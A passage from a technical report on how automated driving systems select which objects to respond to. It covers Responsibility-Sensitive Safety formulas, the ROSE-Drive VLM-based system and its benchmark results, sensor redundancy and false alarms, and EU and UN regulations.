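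For moving objects, the check also has to predict which cells will be occupied next. In the street scene from section 1, the ego vehicle's path stays clear until the pedestrian steps into it. By then the vehicle is 8 m away, but it needs 21 m to stop. The check must also keep an object's past positions when its class changes, which Uber's software did not do in Tempe (section 9).

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

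Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that limit what a planner may do. The rules turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. When one car follows another, the minimum safe gap is:

d_min = max(0, v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f))

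Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time and then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

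*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a response time of 0.6 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 6 m/s² for the front car. With those values, the safe gap to the car ahead in the street scene is 8.8 + 28.9 − 8.3, or about 29 m, so the actual gap of 30 m is just enough.

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule.

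The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap would be 33 m and the ego vehicle would already be too close. The worst-case method of Mori and colleagues (section 2) has the same form but uses harsher values and gives 87 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because extreme caution would stop traffic from flowing normally.

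RSS suits object selection because it checks each road user separately and then applies the strictest limit. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of road users, so the system can check all of them without first choosing which ones to check. RSS also handles the two crashed cars from section 7, because either one alone is a reason to stop. But it still needs a detector to find the objects and measure their speeds and positions.

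### Assumptions about hidden areas

RSS lets a car assume that hidden road users keep to reasonable speeds. Otherwise the car could never pull out past a building, because a fast enough car might always be approaching from behind the building. RSS also lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't step out.

Under that assumption, the ego vehicle could pass the parked van in the street scene without slowing down. If a child ran out too close for the vehicle to stop, the vehicle would generally not be responsible under RSS, which may be a reasonable way to assign blame but doesn't protect the child.

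Engineers can choose a stricter assumption, such as that a child could appear 10 m ahead. If the ego vehicle reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s², it would have to pass the van at no more than 8.8 m/s (32 km/h) to stop in time. Doing this beside every parked vehicle would slow traffic on many streets, but it makes more sense near a school.

### ROSE-Drive

ROSE-Drive, which Huang and colleagues tested in the CARLA simulator, combines several of these safeguards with a small vision-language model (VLM). An existing driving model does most of the driving. A camera and lidar network tracks the surrounding objects, and geometric rules use the tracks to list candidate relations, such as a stream of traffic that the car has to merge into. The VLM processes recent images four times per simulated second and proposes which relations the car should act on.

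Before a proposal can move the car, the software has to match it to objects and road regions that the sensors currently detect, so an invented cyclist should match nothing and have no effect. The software also checks that one of its driving skills applies and that no other task is using the same controls. The skill then uses measured positions and speeds. For a merge, it predicts which parts of the road other vehicles will occupy over the next 8 s.

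A task continues even if the VLM stops proposing it, which protects against the unsteady selection that Kung and colleagues measured (section 9). In one test, the VLM stopped selecting an obstacle while the car was still 2.6 m to the side of its original position in the lane, and the car still returned to that position. Before a merging task ends, the software checks the gaps in front and behind with the RSS formula, then gives the driving model control for a trial of up to 2 s. If the trial goes badly, the task takes over again.

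Finally, a safety filter checks every command against tracked objects, lidar occupancy and traffic rules, whatever the VLM proposes. The car can therefore still brake for an object the VLM left out.

Huang and colleagues used coding agents to improve the skills and rules between tests. The fairest results come from routes they kept out of that process. The table compares the driving model AutoMoT without and with ROSE-Drive.

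| Routes kept out of development | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive v0.0.3 (138 routes) | 97.6 → 97.9 | 93% → 93% |
| Bench2Drive v0.0.4 (160 routes) | 87.2 → 98.4 | 73% → 95% |
| Fail2Drive (132 routes) | 79.5 → 91.8 | 69% → 95% |
| Longest6 (36 routes) | 25 → 52 | not reported |

AutoMoT had little room for improvement on the first set. The gains on the others are large, but a score of 52 on Longest6 is still far from reliable driving.

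Another test compared versions of the system on 62 routes, 18 of which Huang and colleagues had added because AutoMoT did badly on them. Each version drove each route once.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60 | 0 |
| No checks or trial before the driving model resumes | 55 | 4 |
| Simple decision trees instead of the VLM's judgments | 50 | not reported |
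| AutoMoT with only the added perception and safety filter | 41 | 17 |
| AutoMoT alone | 39 | not reported |

The safety filter and extra perception added only two successful routes to AutoMoT's total. A filter that acts mainly by braking can't find a gap in traffic or plan a way around an obstacle, so it is a poor substitute for responding early to the right object. The drop from 60 to 50 with decision trees suggests that good selection still matters when the other checks are in place. Huang and colleagues did not test the full system without its safety filter, so it isn't clear how many collisions the filter prevented.

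### When two channels miss the same object

A second detection channel helps only if it finds objects that the first one misses. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of relevant objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a shared cause, both miss the same object about 0.1% of the time, roughly ten times as often. Independent misses contribute only 0.008 percentage points of that total, so halving them would barely reduce it.

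Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence with a factor c:

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses)

Independent channels have a c of 1, and the shared cause in the illustration raises it to about 11. For three channels that decide by majority, each with a miss rate of at most p, the combined miss rate is at most 3 × c × p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that engineers could use this bound to support a target of one dangerous sensing error per billion hours by testing each channel for about 100,000 hours. But that works only if c is small, and measuring c directly means observing joint failures, which are so rare that the tests would need to be much longer.

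The argument for a small c is that different sensors fail in different ways. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects. In fog or snow, a camera may miss an object, while lidar may report one that isn't there. These are good reasons to combine sensors, but channels can also share training data, a faulty map or a blocked view. A child behind the van, for example, is hidden from both the camera and the lidar.

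ROSE-Drive's checks could miss the same object as the driving model AutoMoT, because both use features from the same pretrained perception network. If those features don't capture a pedestrian, the pedestrian could be missing from both AutoMoT's plan and ROSE-Drive's tracked objects. The lidar occupancy check offers some separate protection. SimLingo, another driving model that Huang and colleagues tested, has its own camera network and so shares less with the checks. Its score on Bench2Drive v0.0.3 rose from 85.1 to 95.2 with ROSE-Drive, but that doesn't show how often SimLingo and the checks missed the same object.

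### The cost of caution

How a system combines its channels also affects false alarms. The illustrative figures below assume independent channels that each miss 1% of dangers and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe situations.

| Arrangement | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can trigger braking | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 2% | 0.01% |
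| Three channels, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

False alarms can be dangerous too, since a car that brakes hard at speed for no reason may be hit from behind. They can also lead engineers to weaken a safeguard, as Uber did when it added a one-second pause before emergency braking. Even justified interventions have drawbacks. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, notes that the required responses can make the ride uncomfortable and increase fuel use.

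In the RiskBench test from section 6, the 10 m rule found the dangerous object in collision scenes more often than RiskWorld did, but its false-alarm rate was about seven times as high. ROSE-Drive's results don't include a rate of needless braking, but AutoMoT completed 91% of the average Longest6 route with ROSE-Drive, up from 70% without it, so the added caution didn't leave it stuck more often overall.

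With ROSE-Drive, AutoMoT's median processing time fell from 171 to 107 ms because the system often reuses an earlier plan. But the slowest tenth of steps took at least 340 ms, up from 180 ms, and a car at 14 m/s travels 4.8 m in 340 ms. The simulator waits for the software at each step, so these delays probably had little effect on the driving scores.

### What the rules require

A car can miss an object even when every part works as designed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers this under "operational safety", which includes freedom from unreasonable risk due to false or missed detections. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with human drivers in comparable situations. An overall comparison could hide a higher risk to one group, such as children.

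The regulation requires manufacturers to document how they tested object detection and response. It defines this task as detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, then preparing and carrying out a response. The definition doesn't list choosing which objects to focus on as a separate step.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out tests for automated valet parking. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers first place this object near the parked car, and the car must not set off. They then place it on the car's route, for example behind a curve or just past a ramp. Other tests use moving objects, some of them obstructed.

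These tests check selection indirectly, because a car that detects an object but doesn't select it could fail them. But most of the steps involve one object at a time, and a selection error is more likely when the system has to choose among many.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft regulation requires a system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events. Compliance therefore depends on which objects count as relevant, and the definitions in section 2 differ on this.

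The global regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor their vehicles after deployment, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. A manufacturer could include tests of object selection in its safety case, but the summary lists no separate requirement for them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence to supply. UN experts were still revising that guidance in 2026.

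The global regulation takes effect through each country's own rules, according to a notice in the US Federal Register. China's representative told a UN working group that China's national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of a companion text on vehicle approval, UN Regulation No. 185, on July 30, 2026. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

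In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK made a proposal about "detected objects" in the rules for data recorders, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). To tell a detection failure from a selection failure after a crash, investigators would need a record of both the objects the system detected and the ones it selected.
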